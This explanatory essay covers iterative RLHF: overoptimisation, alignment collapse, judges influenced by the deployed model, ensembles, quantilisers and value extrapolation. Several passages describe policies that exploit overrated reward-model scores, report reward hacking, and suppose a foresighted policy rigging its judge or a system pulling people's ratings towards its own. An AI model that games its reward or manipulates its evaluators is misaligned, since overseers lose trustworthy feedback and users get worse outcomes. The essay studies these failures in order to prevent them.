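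Wolf and colleagues compared the full range of scores from the reward model with those from the gold model, and found that the two grew further apart again late in training in every round. The average scores did not fully show this mismatch, which matters because a policy can learn to produce a few badly overrated outputs even if the reward model is accurate on average.

Retraining the reward model also did not reliably repair a policy that had already learned to exploit an earlier one. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway back worked better but couldn't repair the worst runs. Gao and colleagues' prediction assumed that training would continue from the latest policy, so developers shouldn't rely on the predicted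 gains without checking that the policy can still improve.

Pooling probably helped partly because it provided more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had about 4,000 comparisons, while a model using only the latest labels had 1,000. In the earlier study, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If a similar threshold applied here, the first round was a weak baseline. But the newer labels also helped, since reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 did much better than the first round's model, which had the same number.

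### When retraining reinforces an error

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) found in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can make errors worse even when the judge is perfect. In a feedback loop they call *alignment collapse*, the policy produces low-quality outputs that the reward model overrates. Those outputs become the data for the next reward model, and retraining on them can reinforce the errors that the policy was exploiting.

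In one simulation, the true value of an action had a single sharp peak, and a small network served as the reward model, learning to estimate that value from the 50 most recent samples. Standard training moved the policy towards the peak and then away from it. This was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true values, and a larger network often did much better. The result is compatible with the more encouraging one from Wolf and colleagues, whose best method kept all the old labels, but it suggests that success depends on the size of the reward model and the data kept for training it.

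Gauthier and colleagues propose that the policy should account for how its outputs will change the reward model. In the simplest practical version, developers add a correction to each output's score, proportional to how much the score changed when they last retrained the reward model. If retraining cut an answer's score from 5 to 3, the correction is negative, because the old score was evidently too high and the new one may still be too high.

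An experiment tested the idea on a language model with 1 billion parameters, using a second, frozen language model as the judge during training. A third model compared answers to 817 questions. It rated the answers from the corrected training better than those from standard training in 242 cases and worse in 201, and called the rest ties. A version that calculated the correction from the training judge's actual preferences won by 440 to 256, but developers do not normally have a judgment of every candidate answer from a policy.

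This kind of foresight helps because the policy can't influence the judge. A policy that looks ahead won't pursue an inflated score that the next round of labels will correct. If the process were riggable, the same foresight could give the policy an incentive to change the judge's answers instead.

### A judge that counts as right everywhere

In all these experiments the judge is fixed, and the researchers treat its preferences as correct for every output, however strange. This is a sensible way to study how well a reward model learns from a judge. But a gold reward model is a trained network, so it has to extrapolate when the policy produces something unlike the gold model's training data, and the researchers still treat the resulting score as correct.

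Suppose the gold model in the planning example were r1, and developers started with r2 as their reward model. They would use the gold model to score forty hours, get a high score, and retrain on it. After a few rounds, their reward model would match r1 and the measured overoptimisation would disappear. But the policy would now plan forty hours, which is worth −40 to the person living that week.

Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their study. Their method measures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They give the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball as a simple example of the second mismatch, and say that other examples raise harder philosophical questions.

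The findings about retraining are still useful. They suggest that developers should keep old labels, be ready to restart the policy, and not expect every extra round to help as much as the first few. They show that a reward model can match its judge more closely, but a closer match has different consequences if the judge's answer depends on the wording or on the system, as two small calculations can illustrate.

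### More labels from the same wording

Return to the panel whose majority depends on the question. Judges choose between option A, approving the teddy bears, and option B, rejecting them. With one wording 60% choose A, and with an equally fair wording 40% do. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the difference between the scores of A and B that best fits a share p choosing A is

score gap = ln(p / (1 − p)).

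This gives ln(0.6 / 0.4) = +0.41 for the first wording and ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41 for the second. With n independent labels, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary if developers repeated the survey, is about 1 / √(np(1 − p)):

| Wording used | Labels | Learned gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | +0.41 | 0.20 |
| First | 10,000 | +0.41 | 0.02 |
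| Second | 100 | −0.41 | 0.20 |
| Second | 10,000 | −0.41 | 0.02 |

With 100 labels from the first wording, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.81, so the developers can barely tell that A is ahead. With 10,000, it runs from 0.37 to 0.45, and they can be almost certain that A is ahead. But if they had used the other wording, they would have been equally certain that B was ahead. The extra labels reduced the random error but not the effect of the wording.

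The formula doesn't include the wording, so a reward model trained this way necessarily includes the wording's effect in the value it assigns to the bears. If the developers pooled equal numbers of labels from both wordings, they would only become equally confident that the gap is zero.

An ordinary test on held-out labels would not reveal the problem, because the reward model accurately predicts answers to the question the developers asked. If they set aside some labels from the first wording, the model will predict that 60% of judges choose A, and about 60% will have done so. Unlike random errors such as those in Wu's experiments, the wording's effect cannot average out, because it pushes the answers in one direction.

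Policy training can turn this modest majority into nearly uniform behaviour. With the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the best policy's odds of choosing A over B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(gap/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 0.1 and the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, the first wording produces a policy that chooses A about 98% of the time, and the second produces one that chooses B just as often. A difference of 20 percentage points among the judges becomes a difference of about 97 points in the system's behaviour.

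### Labels that follow the model

The second calculation concerns influence. Suppose judges who have had no contact with the system would give the forty-hour week an average rating of 1. Judges who use the assistant pick up some of its view from what it recommends, so their average rating is 1 plus half the score that the deployed value model gives. After each round, the developers retrain the model to match the latest ratings and deploy it again:

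| Rounds of retraining | Model's score | Judges' average rating | Gap between them | Model's distance from the uninfluenced rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| Very many | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The model matches the uninfluenced rating after the first round of retraining, and every later round moves it further away. The developers still have reason to think that retraining is working, because the gap between the model and the judges halves each round. By the end, the model predicts the judges perfectly but is as far from the uninfluenced rating as it was at the start.

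Starting from a different score wouldn't reveal this. A model that began at 10 would go to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and also settle at 2. Two teams that started on opposite sides of 2 could compare their final models and take their agreement as confirmation.

The strength of the influence determines whether and where retraining settles. If the judges' rating is 1 plus b times the model's score, with b between 0 and 1, retraining settles at 1 / (1 − b). With b at 0.9, this is 10. With b at 1.1, the scores go 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and grow without limit. Judges might also react against the system, which would make b negative. With b at −0.5, retraining settles at about 0.67, below the uninfluenced rating of 1.

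Pooling the labels from all rounds, which worked best against a fixed judge, slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the model learns the average of all the ratings so far and b is one half, its score goes 0, 1, 1.25, 1.375 and 1.45. After a hundred rounds it reaches about 1.89 and is still rising toward 2, because the early ratings count for less as new ones accumulate.

Nobody has measured b for a novel state, and real influence is unlikely to be linear. For judges who never use the system and see only a neutral description of a state, b might be close to zero. The calculation shows only that a shrinking gap between model and judges, the usual sign of progress, also appears when the judges are moving towards the model.

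### A stable model may still be a bad one

*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a customer to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the results, the model learns from outcomes that its own predictions helped to produce.

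They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Retraining then follows the rule

θ(next) = the parameters with the lowest average error on D(θ(now)).

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible error on the data its deployment produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. In the forty-hour example, the stable model scores the week at 2. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data its own deployment produces.

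Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the error measure curves around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly its slope can change when the model or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε must be less than 1. This holds for the judges who moved half a point for each point in the model's score, but not for those who moved 1.1 points.

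Retraining may never settle if the condition fails. Suppose judges rate a plan 1 whenever the model scores it below one half, and 0 otherwise. If the model first scores the plan 0, retraining will move the score to 1, then back to 0, and so on forever. Developers who looked at any one round would see the judges give a firm and unanimous answer.

Even when the condition holds, the stable model need not be the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show this, which translates easily to judges. Suppose a panel answers two kinds of question. Without any influence, 70% of judges approve on the first kind and 30% on the second. For every 10 points by which the model's prediction differs from 50%, the judges move 2 points in the same direction. The results for the first kind of question are as follows, and those for the second are their mirror image:

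| Model | Predicted approval | Resulting approval | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches uninfluenced judges | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the panel's actual approval by nearly 7 points. It still has the lowest error because it makes the judges more unanimous, which makes individual answers easier to predict. Fewer prediction errors may be a reasonable goal for a lender, but developers who want to know what people value should not want a model that predicts answers better by making people agree. Neither the stable nor the optimal model gives the 70% approval rate that the panel would show without the model's influence.

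Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the influence is weak, given further conditions on the error measure. This is reassuring about prediction error, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples of problems in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model. In some of them, repeated retraining is certain to converge on that model.

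The theory applies only loosely to language models. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in a reward model can cause a large change in the policy trained against it, so the limit on how far the data may shift generally doesn't hold, even with a fixed judge. The curvature condition is also doubtful, since Gauthier and colleagues note that large neural reward models do not satisfy a version of it everywhere. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one condition fails.

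Even with a guarantee, a model typically approaches the stable point without reaching it, so, according to the survey, developers stop once the updates are small enough. With the forty-hour judges and a threshold of 0.1, they would stop at a score of about 1.94. The small final update would show that the model had nearly stopped changing, not that it was right.

### Checks on a retrained model

Agreement among retrained models is therefore not evidence that they are correct. Five reward models trained on 10,000 labels from one wording will agree closely on the sign and size of the gap, and models from many different starting points can settle on the same influenced rating. Developers need evidence that did not come from the same process:

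1. Keep some wordings out of training. Train on answers to some of the fair versions of a question, and test the reward model on answers to the rest.
2. Ask judges who have had no exposure to the system. Recruit a new group in every round, and give them an independent description of the state.
3. Ask old questions again. In each round, repeat a random sample of questions from earlier rounds, with both the original judges and new ones, and compare the average answers over time.

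The first check would expose the problem with the teddy bears. A model trained on the first wording predicts 60% approval, but 40% of judges who read the second wording approve. With just under 100 judges for each wording, developers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. They should choose the held-out wordings before training and keep them out of later rounds. Once they have trained a model on a wording, good predictions for that wording no longer show that the model will predict well for others.

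The second check would reveal the drift in the forty-hour example. When the model's score is 1.75, exposed judges give an average rating of 1.875 and unexposed judges give 1. Dividing the difference of 0.875 by the model's score gives 0.5, the strength of the influence. Developers could repeat this estimate each round to see whether the influence is growing. The groups would need to be comparable, because people who choose to use a planning assistant may already have liked the idea of it.

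Pooling assumes that a label from the first round still means what it did, and developers can test this by asking the old questions again. A few changed answers are not alarming, because a judge's answers vary on repetition even when nothing has happened to the judge. It is more worrying if the average moves steadily towards the model's own score, especially if new judges without exposure don't show the same shift. If the average stays the same even though the policy has changed greatly, developers can be somewhat more confident in keeping the old labels.

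These checks follow from calculations rather than from trials on large systems, and their results are harder to interpret in a novel state. Suppose that people who have lived with forty planned hours a week for a year rate it 1.9, and people who have only read about it rate it 1. Either the assistant's influence or the experience itself could explain the difference. A second assistant, trained separately and with a low score for the forty-hour week, would help to distinguish these explanations. If its users also moved towards 1.9, the experience would be the more likely cause. If they moved towards its low score, the developers would have good evidence that each group had learned its rating from its assistant.

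## Deciding how to act when the answers do not settle the matter

After all these checks, a panel may still reverse its verdict when the wording changes, or people who have lived with the assistant may still disagree with people who haven't. The system will often have to act before anyone resolves this, even if acting only means leaving things as they are. Developers can have the system weigh the conflicting value models cautiously, limit how hard it optimises, postpone the decision, or work out what people's values imply.

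### Three plans and two value models

Suppose a system can carry out plan A, B or C, and two value models fit everything the judges have said. The first model scores the plans 20, 5 and 2, and the second scores them −6, 4 and 2. The choice depends on how the developers combine the scores:

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 7 | 4.5 | 2 | A |
| Lower of the two scores | −6 | 4 | 2 | B |
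| Average minus a tenth of the variance | −9.9 | 4.5 | 2 | B |
| Average, after multiplying the second model's scores by ten | −20 | 22.5 | 11 | B |
| Lower score, after adding 30 to each of the second model's scores | 20 | 5 | 2 | A |

Averaging favours A because 20 outweighs −6. Multiplying the second model's scores by ten leaves its ranking of the plans unchanged, but averaging then favours B. To average sensibly, developers need to know how many points on one model are worth a point on the other, and they can't learn this from the judges' answers. The Bradley-Terry-Luce formula gives each model a scale, but that scale measures how predictable people's choices are, not how much is at stake. Nearly everyone would choose a ripe banana over a rotten one, while people are divided over which patient should get a kidney, so the formula puts a larger gap between the bananas than between the patients.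 Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, say that developers may have to calibrate such scores against a common outside target. There may be no such target for a novel state.

Taking the lower score has a different weakness. Adding 30 to all of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions about what judges will choose, but it makes the rule favour A. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum is meaningless if each reward model sets its own zero. When training their models, they added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This makes the minimum well defined, but a different convention could lead to a different choice.

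Neither rule helps if both models are wrong about B in the same way. If B is really worth −50, the lower score is still 4, and the variance penalty is tiny because the models agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect such an error from the scores alone, because lowering B's true value by any amount and raising both models' errors by the same amount leaves every score unchanged.

Adding models helps little when their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones would, and averaging a hundred reduces it slightly less than averaging two independent ones would.

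### Treating the reward as evidence

The same kind of caution can apply to a reward that a designer writes by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(βV),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Working backwards gives a probability for each possible true reward. Two rewards that would produce the same behaviour in training count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down.

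"Inverse Reward Design" uses as its main example a robot that Alice wants to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her training maps contain no lava, but 5% of the squares on the test maps are lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive across it. A robot using inverse reward design considers some candidate rewards that penalise lava and others that don't, because Alice's reward would have worked equally well in training whichever candidate was correct. It then compares routes by their worst result under any candidate and picks the best one, so it goes around the lava.

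The method also handled a simple case of reward splintering. Two sensors agreed about every kind of ground in training, but in the test, one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors classified correctly. It also avoided lava in a harder version, in which it received only 50 numerical measurements of each square. It did less well when Alice's reward depended on a program that first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot's candidate rewards were weighted sums of the measurements, and sums that matched behaviour planned from the classifications were harder to find.

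Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one. They expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential, but this again relies on the judgment of people who have no experience of the new situation either.

They also found that the cautious choice depends on a reference point. If one action counts as zero under every candidate reward, a worst-case planner will choose it unless some other action is better under all of them. The panel was divided over the teddy bears, with approval leading rejection by 0.41 under one wording and trailing it by 0.41 under the other. If rejection is set to zero, approval scores −0.41 at worst, so the cautious choice is to reject the bears. But if the company is already making them and the developers set approval to zero, the cautious choice is to continue. In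 a case like this, being cautious just means keeping to the reference action, which someone has to choose.

### Cautious ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested worst-case and variance-penalised scores on language models in 2023. The main experiments used five small reward models, with a large gold reward model in place of human judges, and the researchers deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 candidate answers, both scoring rules prevented overoptimisation, but a plain average did not. All three rules beat the typical single reward model by up to about 75%, or about 30% without the reversed labels.

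In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimisation required combining the cautious rules with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance. These gains are substantial, but the study did not include retraining the reward models on new labels, so it is unclear whether the gains would persist in the query-and-retrain loop.

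Later results are more mixed. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from real people and found that taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the alternatives, such as the average or the median. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from the combined verdicts of several evaluators. Late in training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as with a single evaluator. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more cautious training on fixed data can make reward hacking worse once the model starts learning from new experience. This could also happen in the loop, where new experience arrives in every round.

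The rules in the three-plan example are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula:

cautious score = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is the score from each model. With a very large β, this is close to the average, and with a very small one it is close to the lowest score. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. For the three plans, the choice changes from B to A when β rises above about 33. The judges' answers don't say what β should be.

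This formula is one kind of smooth minimum, which Armstrong has suggested as a deliberately over-cautious rule for a system to start with. Once the system has learned how easily a small mistake about people's values can spoil an outcome, it could replace the rule with a better one. In his AXRP interview, he gives another example, adding up the logarithms of the rewards. Multiplying one model's scores by ten then adds the same amount to every plan's total, so the choice no longer depends on the scale. It still depends on where zero is set, because negative numbers have no logarithm. Plan A would need a new zero before it could have a score.

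Armstrong argues for mixing rewards on the grounds that people's values usually have diminishing returns. Nobody knows how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but most answers people might give lead to a world with both art and living people. He calls such mixtures a placeholder and accepts that they fail when values are directly opposed. For example, a reward for human flourishing combines easily with one for paperclips but not with one for suffering.

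How well caution works when a panel's judgments are unreliable depends on how developers use the answers. If they train a separate value model on each wording of a question, the models will disagree and the system will hold back. The system can also hold back when judges have no settled answer, because models trained on different sessions may disagree. Pooling the answers before training would hide both problems. Caution does not protect against a factual mistake that all the judges share, or against a system that has influenced them all in the same direction.

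### Limiting how hard the system optimises

A system could also avoid searching for the best plan. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design, the *quantiliser*, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantiliser starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same position. It ranks them by the value model's score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

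Because a quantiliser picks at random from the top 10% of ordinary actions, it can make any action at most ten times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. If the harm that the value model misses is never negative, this guarantees that the expected amount of that harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. For example, if one action in 10,000 does 1,000 points of hidden harm and the rest do none, ordinary behaviour does 0.1 points of harm on average. Picking from the top 10% does at most 1 point on average, and picking from the top 1% does at most 10. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action does the full 1,000 if that action is the harmful one.

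Developers already do something similar when they generate N answers and keep the best. An action's chance of appearing among N samples is at most N times its original chance, so the same guarantee holds with N in place of ten. The guarantee is very weak with 12,500 candidates, the largest number in the ensemble experiments.

Keeping the assistant to people's ordinary actions means missing the benefits that only other actions would bring. Suppose people let the assistant plan anywhere from zero to two hours, with every amount equally common, and the assistant picks from the top 10% according to r1. It will plan between 1.8 and 2 hours, which is worth about 1.7 on average if r2 is right. That is better than the 0.9 that people average by themselves and far better than the −40 from maximising r1, but it is less than the best week, which is worth 5.

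The guarantee also depends on what counts as ordinary. If one person in a hundred already had forty hours planned, a quantiliser picking from the top 1% would always choose forty. MIRI mentions that quantilisers do badly in repeated games, perhaps because the increases in likelihood multiply at each step. A system that picks from the top 10% separately at each of ten steps could make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was among people.

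Within these limits, quantilisers tolerate all four kinds of judge failure, because their guarantee holds even if mistaken, badly worded, manipulated or unsettled answers spoil the ranking. But the guarantee depends on the system not changing how the people who supply the ordinary actions behave.

Another way to limit optimisation is to restrict the system to states where the value models agree. If r1 and r2 may differ by at most 1 point, the assistant can plan about 4.5 hours, which is worth about 3.5 under r2. This limit prevents the disaster at forty hours and keeps more than two-thirds of the possible benefit. But with the five networks that all learned more is better, the same limit would allow 25 hours, which r2 scores at about −6. Requiring agreement keeps the system away from questions on which different wordings or sessions have produced different models, but it does not prevent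 errors that all the models share.

Staying near familiar data avoids this dependence on agreement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises outputs whose representations in the reward model lie far from those of ordinary outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each candidate's score before choosing the best. Under a strict version of this limit, no failure in judges' answers about novel states would matter, because the system would never act on those answers. But the system would also miss any novel state that is valuable, such as the pot of gold.

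### Waiting, and moving in small steps

If a decision can wait, developers can move towards the unfamiliar state gradually and ask people again along the way. They could let volunteers go from two hours to four, then six, then eight, with a few months at each level, instead of asking about forty planned hours.

This makes the questions easier and more informative. If r1 is right, 88% of people who are used to eight hours will prefer ten. If r2 is right, only 55% will. On average, about ten of these comparisons would be enough to favour the true model by twenty to one, whereas it would take roughly 1,300 comparisons of two hours with none. If r2 is right and the volunteers overshoot to twelve hours, they lose only 0.2 points compared with the best week, and can go back.

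*Inverse reward design* can be combined with this approach. The project *Risk averse batch active inverse reward design* recalculates the likely true rewards as batches of new situations arrive and bases a risk-averse policy on them. The policy therefore need not stay equally cautious forever, as long as each batch provides some new evidence.

Going slowly mainly helps with factual mistakes, because judges find out what the next step is like. It also gives people time to form a settled view, and developers time to try other wordings. It offers the least protection against the system's influence, since the volunteers use the assistant throughout. If they compare each level only with the one before, they could end up far from where they started without approving of the total change. Some volunteers should therefore stay at two hours, and others should go back to two hours for a while before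 comparing that level with their latest one.

Small steps are not always reversible. People who stop planning their own weeks may lose the habit, and the friends they used to see may have made other arrangements. Even a single prototype of the teddy bears could do irreversible harm. If it can suffer, destroying it does not undo the suffering, and if it has preferences, destroying it may be a further wrong. Developers could start with tissue that nobody has reason to think is sentient, but they would learn less about the question that divided the panel.

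The value of waiting depends on how much better the later answer will be. Suppose an irreversible plan is equally likely to be worth 40 or −40, and waiting a year loses 5. Acting now has an expected value of zero. If the judges will know the truth after a year, waiting has an expected value of 15, because the developers will go ahead only if the plan is good. If the judges will still be guessing, waiting has an expected value of −5. Waiting breaks even if their later verdict has a 62.5% chance of being right. A panel whose answers are no more settled after a year than before may well be right less often than that.

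Sometimes delaying a decision determines the outcome. A donated kidney doesn't keep, so if a hospital postpones the choice between Patient A and Patient B for too long, neither will get it. It would be better to agree on a fallback beforehand, such as a lottery between patients the panel can't choose between. A lottery doesn't require the panel to have a preference, and its odds don't depend on how the choice is worded.

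Delay also does harm when nothing urgent is happening. If r2 is right, a person loses 3.2 points for every week at two hours instead of ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered giving the robot's starting position a value of zero, so that it would try to stay where it was whenever the rewards were very uncertain. Staying put is sensible for a robot on a lawn but not for one on a railway line. Before developers make waiting the default, they need to check that the present situation is safe to stay in.

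### Letting the system extrapolate

Armstrong proposes that once a system can predict or determine people's answers, it should extend their values to new situations by itself. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept beyond the conditions that gave it its meaning, and *value extrapolation* means doing this for concepts that people's values depend on.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. People once defined it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and coincided with everything else that mattered about dying. A police AI that kept this definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors now generally define death by the brain, and if they learned to rebuild brains, they would have to revise the definition again. Each revision keeps as much of the concept's original purpose as possible.

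Machine-learning systems often fail at much simpler versions of this. Franklin and colleagues describe a program that is trained to tell wolves on snow from foxes on grass and may learn only to tell white from green. In the computer game CoinRun, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to run right. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it. One medical classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs was detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them.

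The first step towards a remedy is to generate more than one interpretation of the training data. Armstrong told AXRP about a test his company had built from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Given pictures where the face and the word conflict, the system should produce two interpretations, one that rewards smiles and one that rewards the word. His team did this with fairly standard training methods. They also found that unlabelled examples can reveal which distinctions matter. A picture of two handwritten digits has hundreds of features, such as the left curve of the upper zero, but many pictures with a zero above a one can show that the useful distinction is between the upper digit and the lower.

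The second step is to choose among the candidates. People can do this for wolves and coins because they know what they meant. For the hardest questions about values, Armstrong says there is no true essence of human value to recover, and that several extrapolations may be acceptable. His favourite example is the statement that "all men are created equal", which later generations extended to votes for women. Its writers had not intended this, but he thinks it follows fairly directly from what they wrote. He concludes that extrapolation can succeed or fail, and that only experience will show how often it does each.

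A system that extrapolates from earlier human judgments doesn't ask people to judge a novel state. It can therefore tolerate people who would misunderstand the state, be swayed by how it is described, or have no settled answer. It also gains nothing by influencing their answers about the new state. But any mistake or outside influence in the earlier judgments will carry over.

The main objection is that the people the result is meant to serve can't check it. If they could reliably recognise the right extrapolation, the developers could have asked them directly. Otherwise, a system that has extended their values badly may look the same to them as one that has extended them well. Armstrong admits that what counts as extrapolating "well" is itself a value judgment, which also has to extend to the new situation. Success with wolves or coins is only weak evidence, because somebody knew the answer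 there.

Developers could test a system on moral changes that have already happened, for example by training it only on writing from before 1800 and seeing whether it arrives at the view that women should have the vote. This would be better evidence than a computer game. But the people marking the test would have grown up after the change and would mostly approve of it, while many readers in 1800 would have marked the same answer wrong.
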